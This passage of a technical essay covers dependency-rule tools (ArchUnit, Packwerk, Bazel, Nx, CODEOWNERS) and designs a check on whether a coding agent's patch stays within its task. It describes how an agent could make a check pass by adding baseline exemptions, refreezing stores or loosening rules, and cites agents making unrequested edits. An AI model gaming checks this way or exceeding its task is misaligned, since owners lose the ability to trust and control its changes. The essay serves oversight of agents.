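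None of these depends on line numbers, because one line added at the top of a file shifts everything below it. ArchUnit also ignores the numbers that Java gives to unnamed classes. Changes to a method's parameters still cause trouble, as a user reported in the GitHub discussion *ArchUnit does not update lines or method parameters in frozen files*. A respondent answered that it is hard to decide automatically which changes to accept in every context, and that the user could record the violations again or write a custom matcher that ignores parameters.

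A tool that compares fewer details can miss new violations. If `billing.invoices` already imports `orders.shipping` and an agent adds ten more uses of it, import-linter reports nothing new. ArchUnit would report a call from a method that hadn't made that call before.

Other kinds of code warnings are harder to track through a project's history than forbidden imports. *Mining Fix Patterns for FindBugs Violations* (2017) matched a Java bug finder's warnings by their position within the changed lines, then by the text of the code, and finally by a hash (a short fingerprint) for cases such as moved or renamed files. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) tested the leading method on 3,451 hand-labelled warnings and found that it mismatched some after refactoring or when code shifted. A forbidden import can usually be identified by the names of the importing and imported modules,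 so the main difficulty comes when a module is renamed.

### A patch against 47 stored violations

Suppose the shop's baseline contains 47 violations, the same number as in an example from the guide to ArchTest, a similar tool for Elixir. An agent's patch deletes two forbidden imports and adds one, from `notifications.emails` to `orders.shipping`. It also renames `billing/invoices.py`, which contains three of the stored violations, to `billing/documents.py` without changing its imports. The code now contains 47 − 2 + 1 = 46 violations.

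| | Naive matching | Rename-aware matching |
|---|---|---|
| Stored violations found again | 42 | 45 |
| Reported as new | 4 | 1 |
| Reported as removed | 5 | 2 |

A check that only compares counts would pass this patch, because 46 is less than 47. Naive matching reports the new import along with three old ones, so anyone counting the agent's violations would get four instead of one.

Rename-aware matching takes the list of renamed files from version control, updates the old violations with the new names, and then subtracts them from the violations found after the change. If r stands for this replacement, the new violations are V(after) \ r(V(before)). The replacement has to cover both the importing and the imported file in each violation, since other files may import the renamed one. Git infers renames from how similar two files are, so the method can fail if the agent rewrites most of a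 file while renaming it.

DangerPackwerk, a tool that comments on proposed changes to Packwerk's lists, uses a cruder method. It subtracts the old entries from the new ones, then drops every addition that is in a renamed file or uses a constant defined in one. On a Ruby version of the shop's patch, it would correctly report one new violation. But if the agent had put the new import in the renamed file, the tool would have dropped that too and reported none. According to comments in its code, the tool also raises a false alarm when somebody renames a constant inside a class without renaming the file.

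Teams disagree about whether a renamed violation should keep its exemption. ArchTest treats it as new, on the grounds that the new name shouldn't inherit the old waiver. Packwerk's *Resolving Violations* tells developers to just record the violations that result from renaming or moving code to improve the system's boundaries. Either policy can work for maintaining a code base, but checking what an agent's patch did requires matching violations across renames, except when a file moves between components. If the agent moved `invoices.py` from `billing` to `notifications`, the file's import of `orders` would cross a different boundary, and the check should report it as new.

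### Stale entries

The patch also leaves two entries in the baseline that no longer correspond to any violation. Unless they are removed, the check will pass even if somebody restores the deleted imports. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 480 cases, constructed by applying eight kinds of change at 60 places in three code bases. A baseline that shrinks as violations disappear gave the right verdict in every case, whether it was dependency-cruiser's or Zhang's own. A fixed list was right in 420 cases and failed when a violation disappeared and later returned. Comparing counts was right in 360, and its failures included cases where one violation replaced another. These results depend on which kinds of change Zhang included, so they don't indicate how often real patches cause these errors.

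Some tools fail the build when an exception is no longer needed. Import Linter does so by default if an entry in `ignore_imports` matches no import, and Packwerk checks for stale entries as well as new violations. godep-cruiser (2026), a Go tool modelled on dependency-cruiser, also fails on stale entries, which is an addition to the original according to its readme. However, dependency-cruiser 18.7.0 has an update mode that removes old entries without adding new ones, according to Zhang.

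ArchUnit normally removes stale entries automatically whenever the tests run. This is convenient for people but can cause problems for an agent that runs the tests partway through its work. If the agent has temporarily removed an old forbidden import, ArchUnit deletes the entry, and the import counts as a new violation when the agent puts it back.

A shrinking baseline also depends on a complete scan, because violations in a file the checker failed to read look fixed. In four JavaScript and TypeScript projects, Zhang's checker and a separate reference program could both determine the imports of only 166 of 240 sampled files. The figure ranged from 13 of 60 in the web framework Fastify to 59 of 60 in tRPC, a library for connecting programs. Zhang's design therefore has a third verdict besides accept and reject for incomplete scans, which fails the check and leaves the baseline unchanged.

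### How Flink records a new violation

Apache Flink, a large open-source stream-processing system, uses ArchUnit's frozen rules and keeps the stores in its repository. In Flink's code listing, the folder for the JSON module contains a `stored.rules` file and two violation files with long machine-generated names.

Under Apache's published instructions for the project, a contributor who has removed a violation adds the updated store to the commit. One who has added a violation should first check that the finding is correct and then try to rework the change, because new violations "should be avoided at all costs". If the contributor thinks the rule is wrong, they should report that so the developers can improve it.

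To record the violation anyway, the contributor sets `freeze.refreeze=true` in a configuration file, reruns the tests and reverts the setting. During that run, ArchUnit updates the store to match the current code and reports success. This accepts not only the intended violation but also any others that the same tests find. The only trace in the finished patch is some extra text in the store, which few reviewers would open unprompted.

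The stores need maintenance. ArchUnit looks up each rule's violations by the rule's description, so rewording the description creates a new store and leaves the old one behind. For this reason, Flink's instructions recommend giving each frozen rule a fixed description. A user with more than 70 store files asked ArchUnit's developers on GitHub how the tool could help check that the files were still in order.

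### Patches that change the baseline

A coding agent can follow Flink's procedure as easily as a person can. The build normally uses the baseline as it stands after the patch, so the check computes V(after) \ B(after), and the agent can edit both. In the shop, one added line is enough to reduce the number of new violations from one to zero:

```diff
 ignore_imports =
     billing.refunds -> orders.baskets
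+    notifications.emails -> orders.shipping
```

Recording a new violation is sometimes the right thing to do. Packwerk's guide says that new dependency violations are "never hard-blocked" and that there are many valid reasons to record one, such as an urgent fix for customers or a change that makes a previously hidden dependency visible to the tool. The guide tells developers to resist when the only reason is a rush to deliver a feature. An agent may also have a good reason, but once it has added the entry, the check passes whether or not it had one.

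The simplest remedy is to use the baseline from before the patch and compute V(after) \ B(before). Zhang's design also keeps the baseline, the rules and the program that runs the check outside the agent's control. The agent may change ordinary source code but can't approve its own exceptions. Packwerk's strict mode stops `update-todo` from adding entries for a package, but a patch could also change that setting, which is in the package's own configuration file.

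DangerPackwerk lets developers add entries to the baseline but comments on the proposed change where they do. It limits the number of comments by default because changing one widely used name can alter hundreds of entries.

Edits to the rules or the component map can have the same effect as edits to the baseline, so watching the baseline alone isn't enough. The agent could delete `notifications` from the list of layers, and the contract would no longer cover that component's imports. In Packwerk, it could declare the forbidden package as a permitted dependency. ArchUnit reads a file of ignore patterns, and one line naming a class hides every violation that mentions the class, including future ones. A reliable check applies the old rules and the old map to the new code, and lists any edits to those files separately. If the patch creates a component, the old map doesn't include it, so a person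 has to decide where it belongs.

Removing an entry once its violation is gone is routine. Adding an entry or loosening a rule changes what the project permits, which is seldom part of a request to fix a bug. The shop's owner asked for free shipping on orders over 100 euros. If the patch also lets `notifications` import `orders`, the owner should be told, even if every test passes and the import is useful.

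## Module visibility and ownership boundaries

The web shop has so far kept the import rules for its whole code base in one file. Other tools attach the boundary to the component, so `orders`, for example, has its own list of the code allowed to import it. A team can also record who is responsible for a component. That record applies to every edit to the component, including edits that change no imports, but it doesn't restrict imports.

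### Components that restrict their users

Go has the simplest mechanism, a reserved folder name. According to documentation by Russ Cox, one of the language's developers, only code inside the folder that contains `internal` may import code in or below `internal`. In a Go version of the shop, the team could put the shipping calculation in `orders/internal/shipping`. Any file under `orders` could then import it, but if an agent imported it in `billing`, the `go` command would report the use of an internal package and fail to build the program. The rule can't make exceptions for particular packages, so it also blocks `api`, and `orders` needs a separate public package for `api` to call.

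Java has had modules since version 9, released in 2017. Each module has a file called `module-info.java`:

```java
module com.shop.orders {
    requires com.shop.core;
    exports com.shop.orders.shipping to com.shop.api;
}
```

`requires` lists the modules this one uses, and `exports` lists the packages it offers to others, here only to `api`. Other modules can't use a package missing from the `exports` lines, even if its classes are public. If `billing` imports the shipping package, compilation fails with an error that the package is not visible and that `orders` does not export it to `billing`. Because the compiler reads source, it also catches an import used only for a constant, which ArchUnit can miss in the compiled code. The Java virtual machine checks access again at run time. However, Java ignores the module file if the program's code is on the class path, an older setup that many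 projects still use.

Bazel is a build system for large code bases in many languages. A folder with a `BUILD` file is a package, and the file describes its targets, the things Bazel can build from it. A target can list the packages that may depend on it:

```python
# orders/BUILD
py_library(
    name = "shipping",
    srcs = ["shipping.py"],
    deps = ["//core:money"],
    visibility = ["//api:__pkg__"],
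)
```

If a target in `billing` adds `//orders:shipping` to its `deps`, the build fails during analysis, when Bazel works out what depends on what. According to Bazel's documentation, a target with no visibility list is private to its package unless the package sets a different default. The documentation also suggests retiring an interface by keeping current users on the list and refusing new ones. Such a list is much like a baseline, except that its entries are packages rather than single violations.

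Bazel's ordinary visibility covers only direct dependencies. VirtusLab's *Visibility* explains that if a permitted package wraps a library, anyone who may use the wrapper can also reach the library. A stricter rule covers every path to the library, but it is experimental, and Bazel 9.3.3 enforces it only with a special flag.

### Tags and package files

Nx is a tool for managing many projects in one repository, mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript. Each project has tags in its configuration, and a central list of constraints governs which tags may depend on which. For the shop, one constraint would be:

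```json
{
  "sourceTag": "scope:billing",
  "onlyDependOnLibsWithTags": ["scope:billing", "scope:shared"]
}
```

With Nx's tags, a team can let `billing` import `core`, which is tagged `scope:shared`, but not `orders`, which is tagged `scope:orders`. For JavaScript and TypeScript, a rule in the linter ESLint checks the imports, and its error message lists the tags that the importing project may depend on. Nx's *Enforce Module Boundaries* also describes a checker for other languages, available only on a paid plan. A project without tags can't depend on any other project unless the team explicitly allows it, so a forgotten tag causes a visible failure. This is safer than dependency-cruiser's text patterns, which give no error when they match nothing.

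Tags can also divide a codebase in more than one way at once. Nx's *Imposing Constraints with Module Boundary Rules* gives the example of a shop where `scope` tags let orders import products but not the reverse, and `type` tags let user-interface code import only other user-interface code. An import must satisfy both sets of constraints.

In Packwerk, the importing package makes the declaration:

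```yaml
# billing/package.yml
enforce_dependencies: true
dependencies:
  - core
```

If a file in `billing` uses a constant from `orders`, Packwerk reports a violation, because `billing` doesn't list `orders` as a dependency. Packwerk runs as a separate check, so Ruby will still execute the program.

These tools keep the permission for a dependency in different places, so a patch that loosens a boundary looks different in each. With Packwerk, an agent working on `billing` can add `orders` to a file in `billing`, the component it is already editing. With Bazel, it has to change `orders/BUILD`, so the list of changed files shows that the patch touches a second component. With Java modules, it may have to change both. Bazel's error message suggests modifying the visibility declaration if the developer thinks the dependency is legitimate, and an agent trying to get the build to pass could easily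 follow that suggestion.

### Access, interface and responsibility

These declarations specify two separate things: whether one component may use another at all, and which parts of a component are meant for outsiders. In Java, `requires` covers the first and `exports` mostly covers the second. A call from `billing` to a public function in `orders` respects the interface of `orders` but still breaks the shop's design.

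A third question is who is responsible for the component. On GitHub, a team can record this in a file called `CODEOWNERS`, which pairs patterns of file names with people or teams, and which GitHub can use to request reviews. The shop's file might be:

```
/api/            @shop/checkout
/orders/         @shop/checkout
/notifications/  @shop/checkout
/billing/        @shop/finance
```

| | May this code be used from there? | Is it part of the public interface? | Who is responsible for it? |
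|---|---|---|---|
| Go `internal` | by location only | yes | no |
| Java modules | yes | yes | no |
| Bazel visibility | yes | yes | no |
| Nx tags | yes | no | no |
| Packwerk 3.0 and later | yes | no | no |
| `CODEOWNERS` | no | no | yes |

The first two questions are about dependencies, where one piece of code uses another. The agent that rewrote the shop's shipping email didn't change any dependencies, so its patch would pass these checks, just as it passes the import rules.

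A file's path is enough to identify its owner, so you can list the owners a patch affects from the files it changes, whatever those files import. Of the three kinds of declaration, then, only ownership applies directly to edits. Ownership doesn't show whether an edit was within the task, since a task can legitimately require changes to several teams' files.

The interface declarations help a reviewer estimate how far the effects of an edit might reach. A change to a function that `orders` exports could break its callers in `api`, while a change to a private function can affect those callers only through the exported functions.

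### Shopify's experience with Packwerk

Shopify introduced Packwerk in 2020, reasoning that Ruby has few built-in ways to enforce boundaries and Rails provides only basic layering. In a retrospective published on Rails at Scale, the developers are unusually frank about what the tool failed to do.

Packwerk originally checked privacy as well as dependencies. A package could put its public code in a special folder, and any use of its other code from outside was a violation. Developers liked this because declaring code private was much easier than working out a dependency graph. But they began to concentrate on designing interfaces and neglected whether one package should depend on another at all. They also put code in the public folders that nobody had documented or meant to be public. Shopify removed the privacy checks in version 3.0.

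The dependency checks had a different problem. Packwerk accepted any division into packages, and Shopify had sorted thousands of files into a few dozen components named after areas of commerce, such as "Delivery" and "Checkouts". One model held a shop's billing settings, including whether the shop was fraudulent, and developers had put it in the billing package because of its name. But the program needed the fraud status to handle any request to a shop, so the model belonged at the base of the dependency graph. The lists of violations were enormous from the start and grew with every new feature. Some fixes made the code worse by adding layers of indirection.

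Shopify then tested whether a package with no violations was really independent. The team moved the system's most basic code into a package called Platform Essentials and removed every violation until the package depended on nothing else. In doing so, it found a bug that left stale entries behind when somebody resolved all of a package's violations. Almost nobody had noticed the bug, which suggested to the team that no user had reached that point before. The application failed to start with only this package loaded, because Packwerk had not tracked start-up files or code that Ruby loaded by other means. Running the package's tests in isolation exposed further problems. The work took many months, even though the package was supposed to have no dependencies by design.

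The developers considered removing Packwerk but kept it because it prevented new dependencies in the base layer, and its list of violations was a good way to divide up the work. They also stopped treating a component as a single modular unit. A component now groups one or more packages, so a team can own an area of commerce while the packages reflect how the code runs.

This is one company's account of a very large, old program, and some of the trouble comes from Ruby itself, but it gives reason for caution about judging patches by component boundaries. If violations grew with every feature, ordinary, wanted work at Shopify regularly crossed the declared boundaries. A check that treated every crossing as suspicious would have flagged many good changes. Although the components separated dependencies poorly, they might still be reasonable units for describing tasks, because people usually describe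 tasks by area, such as checkout or billing.

Under GitLab's plan for adopting Packwerk, developers first move files into packages without enforcing anything, and only later require declared dependencies and public interfaces. After the first stage, the project has a component map but no rules, which would already be enough to list the components a patch touched.

### Ownership and defects

If changes by outsiders caused more faults than changes by owners, that would be a reason to look more closely at edits that cross an ownership line. The best-known evidence comes from *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird et al., 2011), a study of Windows Vista and Windows 7. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) summarises that study's design. The 2011 study measured ownership separately for each Windows binary, meaning a compiled program, library or driver. A developer who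 made less than 5% of the changes to a binary was a minor contributor, and one who made more than 5% was a major contributor. The binary's "ownership" was the largest share of changes made by any one developer.

If `core` had received 200 changes, 150 from Ana, 44 from Ben and two each from three other people, Ana's share would be 75%, Ben's 22% and the others' 1% each. `core` would have two major contributors, three minor ones and an ownership of 75%.

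Bird and colleagues compared these measures with the number of defects found before and after release. Binaries with more minor contributors had more defects. Larger, more complex and more heavily changed binaries have both more contributors and more defects, so the researchers also used regression to control for these factors. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023) reports that the number of minor contributors remained strongly related to defects. *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) reports that moving the threshold anywhere between 2% and 10% made no difference to the result.

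Bird also found that a minor contributor to one component was often a major contributor to another that shared a dependency relationship with it, according to *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023). In the shop, this would be a developer of `orders` who changes the rounding in `core`. Edits across ownership lines therefore seem to follow the dependency graph to some extent. If agents behave similarly, many of their edits outside the task component will be in components that it imports or that import it, where it is hardest to tell whether an edit was necessary.

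Later studies only partly confirm the link with defects. Greiler and colleagues repeated the work on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows, analyzing files and folders instead of binaries. Because files have far fewer contributors, the researchers raised the threshold for a major contributor to 50%. The number of minor contributors to a file correlated with its number of fixed bugs at 0.26 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For folders, the percentage of minor contributors correlated with bugs at 0.51 to 0.69.

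Greiler and colleagues also found that weakly owned files, those in which nobody made more than half of the changes, had on average six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. This figure overstates the effect of ownership because a file must have changed at least twice to count as weakly owned, so all the files that changed only once are in the strongly owned group. However, the researchers also found that ownership measures predicted buggy files much better than the number of edits alone.

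The results for open-source projects are weaker. Foucault and colleagues first studied seven Java projects and found no significant correlation between ownership and bugs. They then studied seven projects in six languages, identifying the bug fixes by hand, and did find a relation. However, ownership added little to predictions that already used a module's size, number of changes and number of developers.

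*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) applied the same measures to nine projects at Brightsquid, which makes communication software for healthcare. The number of minor contributors correlated with bugs at only 0.17 on average, whereas the largest share of changes by one developer correlated at −0.63, so files with a dominant developer tended to have fewer bugs. The first correlation may be weak because of the 5% threshold. A developer who made one change to a file falls below 5% only if the file has had more than 20 changes, and few files in small projects have. Adding the number of minor contributors to a regression still improved it significantly in five of the nine projects.

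Studies also define ownership differently. *Code Ownership* (2024) distinguishes measures based on commits from those based on lines of code, and the choice may explain some of the disagreement. Foucault and colleagues note that Rahman and Devanbu, who studied individual lines, found that faulty code was strongly associated with a single developer's contribution. That finding is roughly the opposite of Bird's.

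These studies compare components, not individual edits, so they don't show that a non-owner's edit is more likely to be wrong. A component's difficulty may explain both why it has many contributors and why it has many bugs. Still, the advice Bird and colleagues drew from their results is modest enough to be sensible. They recommend reviewing minor contributors' changes more carefully and discussing them beforehand with somebody who knows the component.

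It is also unclear how to apply the measure to a coding agent. If the agent commits under its own account, it could soon be a major contributor to every component. If it commits under a developer's account, its changes add to that developer's share. Either way, the share does not indicate how much the agent knows about the code, and knowledge of the code was the usual explanation for the effect in people.

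### Where owners and components disagree

The defect studies infer owners from past changes, while a `CODEOWNERS` file lists owners that people have named. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found that 79% of the individual owners named in such files were not among their repository's 100 most frequent committers. Some were reviewers or representatives of an organisation. The results on defects therefore don't carry over to declared owners.

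Many `CODEOWNERS` files don't divide a repository among different owners. Only 675 of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories had one. Lulla and colleagues could parse 645 of these files, and in 244 the only rule was an asterisk, which assigns every file to the same owners. A patch to such a project can't cross an ownership boundary. Where the files had more specific rules, the most common ones covered documentation, build workflows and similar files. Dependency checkers usually ignore these, so ownership rules can flag an unrequested change to the build that no import rule would detect.

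The shop's `CODEOWNERS` file divides the code more finely than most, but its boundaries still differ from the component boundaries. The checkout team owns `api`, `orders` and `notifications`. When the agent fixes the shipping charge and also rewrites the email, an ownership check doesn't flag the extra edit because both edits are in that team's files. The larger the area one team owns, the more unrequested work an agent can do there without being flagged. This could routinely happen at Shopify, where a team's component can contain several packages.

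An edit can cross an ownership boundary without leaving a component if the component is too large to have a single owner. Greiler and colleagues point out that a Windows binary with weak ownership may contain hundreds of files that each have one clear owner.

Shared code is the hardest case. The shop's ownership file lists no owner for `core`, so when an agent changes `round_money`, the lookup returns no one. The finance team would care most, because its invoices might change, but the patch touches none of its files. To find that team, a tool would have to trace the dependency graph from `core` back to the components that import it, then look up their owners. That search would also return the checkout team, and for code as basic as `core` it would often return every team.

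Code sometimes lacks an owner by design. Greiler and colleagues interviewed engineers on Microsoft Office, where the organisation discouraged strong individual ownership but made sure that an expert in the area approved each change. The engineers were comfortable with files that were meant to have many contributors, but worried about files that unexpectedly had many and wanted to find out why. *Governing the Commons* (2024) reports a survey of software teams at a large American firm, which found that collective ownership and shared coding standards helped technical quality.

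An edit to `core` could therefore be routine in one project and alarming in another with the same components and import rules. The shop could add a line that makes both teams owners of `core`. GitHub would then notify both teams, but every change to the shared code would involve them both, even when the task didn't require it.

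## From dependency rules to a check on what a patch touched

A dependency rule restricts which components may import which others, whereas task scope concerns which components a patch edits. For instance, the sample rule in dependency-cruiser's readme forbids files outside the `test` folder from importing files inside it. An agent asked to fix one function could rewrite every test in the project without breaking this rule. But it would break the rule if it imported a test helper into that function's file, even if it edited nothing else.

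Some architects already set separate targets for imports and edits. The arc42 template for documenting software architecture includes a sample quality requirement for adding a rule to one area of a business application, such as pricing. The change should touch at most two modules outside the one that owns the area, and the architecture tests should report no violations. A change can meet either target and miss the other. Only 90% of such changes have to leave unrelated modules alone, so the requirement allows for an occasional edit elsewhere.

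The four patches below and the check built on them are derived from the web shop's rules, not taken from a published method or an existing tool. They show how such a check would work, but not how often it would be right.

### Four patches for one task

The task is the free-shipping complaint about the order of 100.004 euros, and the task component is `orders`.

- P1 compares the unrounded total and deletes the unused import. It edits only `orders`.
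- P2 makes the same repair and also rewrites the way `billing/invoices.py` rounds invoice totals. It adds no import.
- P3 edits only `orders`, but it gets the exact total by importing a function from `billing`.
- P4 edits only `core`. It belongs to a variant of the task in which `round_money` is faulty and cuts off fractions of a cent, so an order of 100.006 euros counts as 100.00 and pays for shipping. The agent repairs `round_money`, and the order then counts as 100.01 and ships free.

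| Patch | Touched components | Import linter | Edits within the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | `orders` | passes | yes |
| P2 | `orders`, `billing` | passes | no |
| P3 | `orders` | fails | yes |
| P4 | `core` | passes | yes |

As a scope check, the linter gets P2 and P3 wrong. P3 does have a real fault, because `orders` can no longer work without `billing`, and the team should ask for a different repair. But P3's list of changed files wouldn't surprise the owner. The owner would complain about P2, which passes because `billing` imports exactly what it did before.

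A simpler rule would flag every edit outside the task component. It would catch P2 but also flag P4, where the owner wants the repair made in `core`.

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) describe a real case like P4. In matplotlib, a Python plotting library, clearing a plot also wiped settings such as which axis labels were hidden. They gave the issue to three agent setups. Two of them patched the calling code in the `axes` folder to restore the settings after the reset. These patches were 45 and 50 lines long, and both failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The third setup went one step down the chain of calls to `axis.py`, which lies outside that folder, and removed the overly broad reset. Its patch was about 20 lines long and was the only one that passed, but a rule confining the agent to the `axes` folder would have rejected it.

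### The touched-component check

P4 is acceptable because `orders` uses `core`. When `orders` misbehaves, the fault may be in `orders` itself or in something it depends on. It is much less likely to be in `billing`, because `orders` doesn't run any of `billing`'s code. The dependency rules contain this information, although the team wrote them for another reason.

Let T be the set of task components. For now, take T as given, either because the request names a component or because a failing test belongs to one. A test of `shipping_fee` belongs to `orders` even if the fault turns out to be in `core`. Let M be the set of touched components, and let t ⇝ c mean that a chain of one or more permitted dependencies leads from t to c. Then:

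- the components the task could plausibly involve: R(T) = T ∪ {c : t ⇝ c for some t in T}
- the flagged components: M \ R(T)

For the free-shipping task, T is {`orders`} and R(T) is {`orders`, `core`}. In the shop, every component that a chain can reach is also one that the rules let T import directly, so a short program is enough:

```python
MAY_IMPORT = {
    "api": {"orders", "billing", "notifications", "core"},
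    "orders": {"core"},
    "billing": {"core"},
    "notifications": {"core"},
    "core": set(),
}

def flagged(task, changed_files):
    touched = {path.split("/")[0] for path in changed_files}
    plausible = set(task)
    for component in task:
        plausible |= MAY_IMPORT[component]
    return touched - plausible
```

With `{"orders"}` as the task, the function returns `{"billing"}` for P2 and an empty set for the other three patches. P3 passes because it edits only `orders`, so the team still needs the linter to catch its forbidden import. All four results are correct, but they are weak evidence for the check because these patches were chosen to separate edits from imports.

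The program takes the first folder in a path as the component. A real project also has tests, documentation and build settings outside its components, and the team has to decide where these belong. A team could reasonably count `tests/orders/` as part of `orders`. If the agent moves a file, the list of changed files should include both the old path and the new one. The check should report edits to the rules or the baseline separately, as a check for new violations should.

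A more explicit alternative is to declare in advance which files each task may change. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a setup in which the user approves a list of tasks and a separate agent carries out each one, with instructions to touch only the files listed for it. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent inventories the files and looks for changes that no task declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most came from the computing environment or from requests the authors made during the work. The agents doing the tasks made only one undeclared change in the monitored folder.

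Requests like the authors' own are also a problem for the touched-component check. If the shop's owner writes halfway through, "and make the invoice show the discount", then `billing` must be added to T, or the check will flag work the owner asked for. But adding components to T never shrinks R(T), because R(T ∪ U) = R(T) ∪ R(U), so in a long session with many requests the check gradually loses the ability to flag anything. Abdo and Brom point out a similar weakness in their inventory, which compares each block with the start of the round. A later task can change a file that an earlier task declared without raising an alarm.

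A list of files is more precise than a set of components, but somebody has to write it before the work starts, when it is hard to know which files the repair will need. A component is easier to name, and the shop's owner, who doesn't read code, could probably pick the right one from five. Methods that predict which files a repair will need could supply T when neither the request nor a test does.

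### Edits that the check accepts

How much the check can flag depends on where the task sits in the layers:

| Task component | R(T) | Components the check can flag |
|---|---|---|
| `core` | `core` | the other four |
| `orders` | `orders`, `core` | `api`, `billing`, `notifications` |
| `billing` | `billing`, `core` | `api`, `orders`, `notifications` |
| `notifications` | `notifications`, `core` | `api`, `orders`, `billing` |
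| `api` | all five | none |

The check is useless for a task in `api`. This is a serious gap because people tend to report what they see on the screen, and the code for that is usually in the top layer. A test that places an order through the shop's public address also belongs to `api`, even when the fault is in `orders`. A failing test of `shipping_fee` alone would reduce R(T) from five components to two. Teams that use the check this way should therefore locate the task with the narrowest failing test they have.

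Edits to `core` are a problem for every task. If an agent changes `round_money` to keep three decimals, which could change every invoice, its patch touches only `core`, as P4 does. A check based only on the task and the touched components must produce the same result for both patches, although the owner would accept only P4.

Shared code is also where an unwanted edit can do the most damage. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, mapped the dependencies between folders in several public repositories, including FastAPI, a Python web framework. Of its 195 folders that count as modules, 171 import the main `fastapi` package, and a change to that package can affect 177, including the package itself. For a task in any of those 171 modules, R(T) includes the main package, so the check would not flag edits to it.

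The check could at least mention that a patch edits widely used code. Tiwari and colleagues require more evidence for changes with wider reach. The smallest changes need only passing tests on the edited modules, while the widest also need a person's approval. *BTAE* (2026), which describes another system for managing agents' work, makes human review mandatory only for the files with the widest reach. In that system's own code, a change to the central data models reaches 268 entities in the project's graph, while a change to one adapter at the edge reaches 14. In the shop, a line such as "this patch edits `core`, which four other components may import" would draw the owner's attention to both the good repair and the bad one.

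Undoing the edit and rerunning the tests, as Goel and colleagues did for each block of changed code, would separate some of the remaining cases. If an agent fixed the comparison in `orders` and also tidied an unrelated function in `core`, the tests would still pass without the tidying, so the task probably didn't need it. The shipping test would fail again without P4. It would also fail without the three-decimal version of `round_money`, which is the only repair in its patch, so somebody still has to read the patch and consider how it affects the invoices.

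The check also accepts any edit inside the task component. Qiu and Gill give an example from the astronomy library astropy. The issue asked for one new argument, `header_rows`, in the code that writes tables in one text format. An agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. In another setup, a reviewing agent asked what would happen if the user called `read()` separately. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing class variable, neither of which the issue required, and the 32-line patch failed the hidden tests. These edits all concern the same table format, so they would normally fall within one component and the check would not flag them.

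### Changed signatures

The check can also raise false alarms. Suppose the owner starts accepting Japanese yen, which have no cents, and asks the agent to make shipping charges round correctly in both currencies. The agent gives `round_money` a second required argument, the number of decimals, and so has to update every existing call, including those in `billing`. The check flags the edit to `billing`, although the invoices would break without it. Lim and Neo's grading instructions class such updates as necessary collateral.

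*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a grading label with a similar exemption. The label marks extra edits outside the functions an agent was supposed to write, except edits those functions mechanically require, such as imports, helper functions and type definitions they use. The target code depends on all of these, so the exemption follows dependencies in the same direction as R(T). It doesn't mention callers, though the label also excludes any edit that has a counterpart in the human version of the change.

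The touched-component check can also cover callers. A public signature here means the name, arguments and result of a function that other components can call. If the patch breaks existing calls by changing a public signature in a touched component in R(T), the check can add the components that directly import the changed function. It should identify them from the imports in the code before the patch, because components that are merely allowed to import the function need no repair.

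P4 changes only the body of `round_money`, so it adds nothing to R(T). The yen patch adds `billing` and any other component that calls the function to R(T). Adding an optional argument with a default value wouldn't add these callers, because old calls would still work.

*StateHarness* (2026), a system that helps coding agents keep track of long projects, makes nearly the same distinction. It searches the repository for affected places when an agent changes a signature, deletes a source file, or replaces a whole file in a way that changes or removes definitions. Edits to a function's body normally don't start this search. The agent then decides which of the candidate places need work.

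It might seem simpler to add the dependents of every touched component and forget about signatures. Tiwari and colleagues' measurements show what that would cost. For each repository, they calculated what share of the modules a change to one module could affect, including the module itself and everything that depends on it through a chain:

| Repository | Modules | Median module | Module at the 90th percentile |
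|---|---|---|---|
| Express (JavaScript) | 35 | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Flask (Python) | 16 | 6.2% | 87.5% |
| Gin (Go) | 7 | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Axum (Rust) | 90 | 1.1% | 91.1% |
| FastAPI (Python) | 195 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In Axum, Flask and FastAPI, a change to the median module affects no other module (in Axum, the 1.1% affected is the changed module itself, one of 90). For most edits in these projects, also allowing edits to a module's dependents would therefore make no difference. But for a few shared modules in Axum and Flask, it would permit edits to roughly nine-tenths of the code base, including many components unrelated to the task. These figures include indirect dependents, so allowing only direct importers would permit edits to fewer modules.

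Even with the narrow addition, an agent could make an unnecessary change to the signature of `round_money` and then rewrite the invoices freely, because `billing` would now be in the permitted set. To prevent this, the check can accept only those changed lines in `billing` that call the changed function or pass values to it. It would then still flag P2's new rounding method, even if the same patch changed a signature in `core`. But the check must now compare lines as well as components, so it is not quite as simple as the dozen lines of Python above.

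### Permitted and actual dependencies

The program above uses the dependencies that the rules permit, but it could instead use those that already exist in the code. Tiwari and colleagues define the same set, which they call a module's "dependency cone", to decide whether an old test result is still valid. The cone contains the module and everything it depends on, directly or through a chain. They reason that a module's test result can become out of date when any module in its cone changes. R(T) relies on the same fact, that a fault in the cone can cause a failure in the module at the top.

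The two versions can differ a lot for a task in `api`. Suppose `api/checkout.py` imports `orders` and `billing`, while only `api/account.py` imports `notifications`. For a task on the checkout page, the check can start from `api/checkout.py` and follow its actual imports, which lead to `orders`, `billing` and `core`. This check flags an agent that also rewrites the shipping email in `notifications`, while a check based on permitted dependencies does not.

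The permitted version also needs rules that yield a usable graph, such as a layers contract or a list of allowed imports. But most projects' written rules only forbid particular imports, as do 176 of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian collected, and a graph built from such rules permits every other import. If the only rule is that the user interface must not import the database code, the interface can still reach it through any third component, so R(T) will usually contain the whole program.

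A check that uses actual dependencies should take them from the code before the patch. Suppose an agent combines P2 and P3, importing `billing` into `orders` and rewriting the invoice rounding. In the graph after the patch, `orders` depends on `billing`, so the check would accept the invoice edit because of an import that the rules forbid. Using that graph could also make the check reject a good patch. P1 deletes an import of `core`, and if that was the last one in `orders`, the graph after the patch no longer connects the two.

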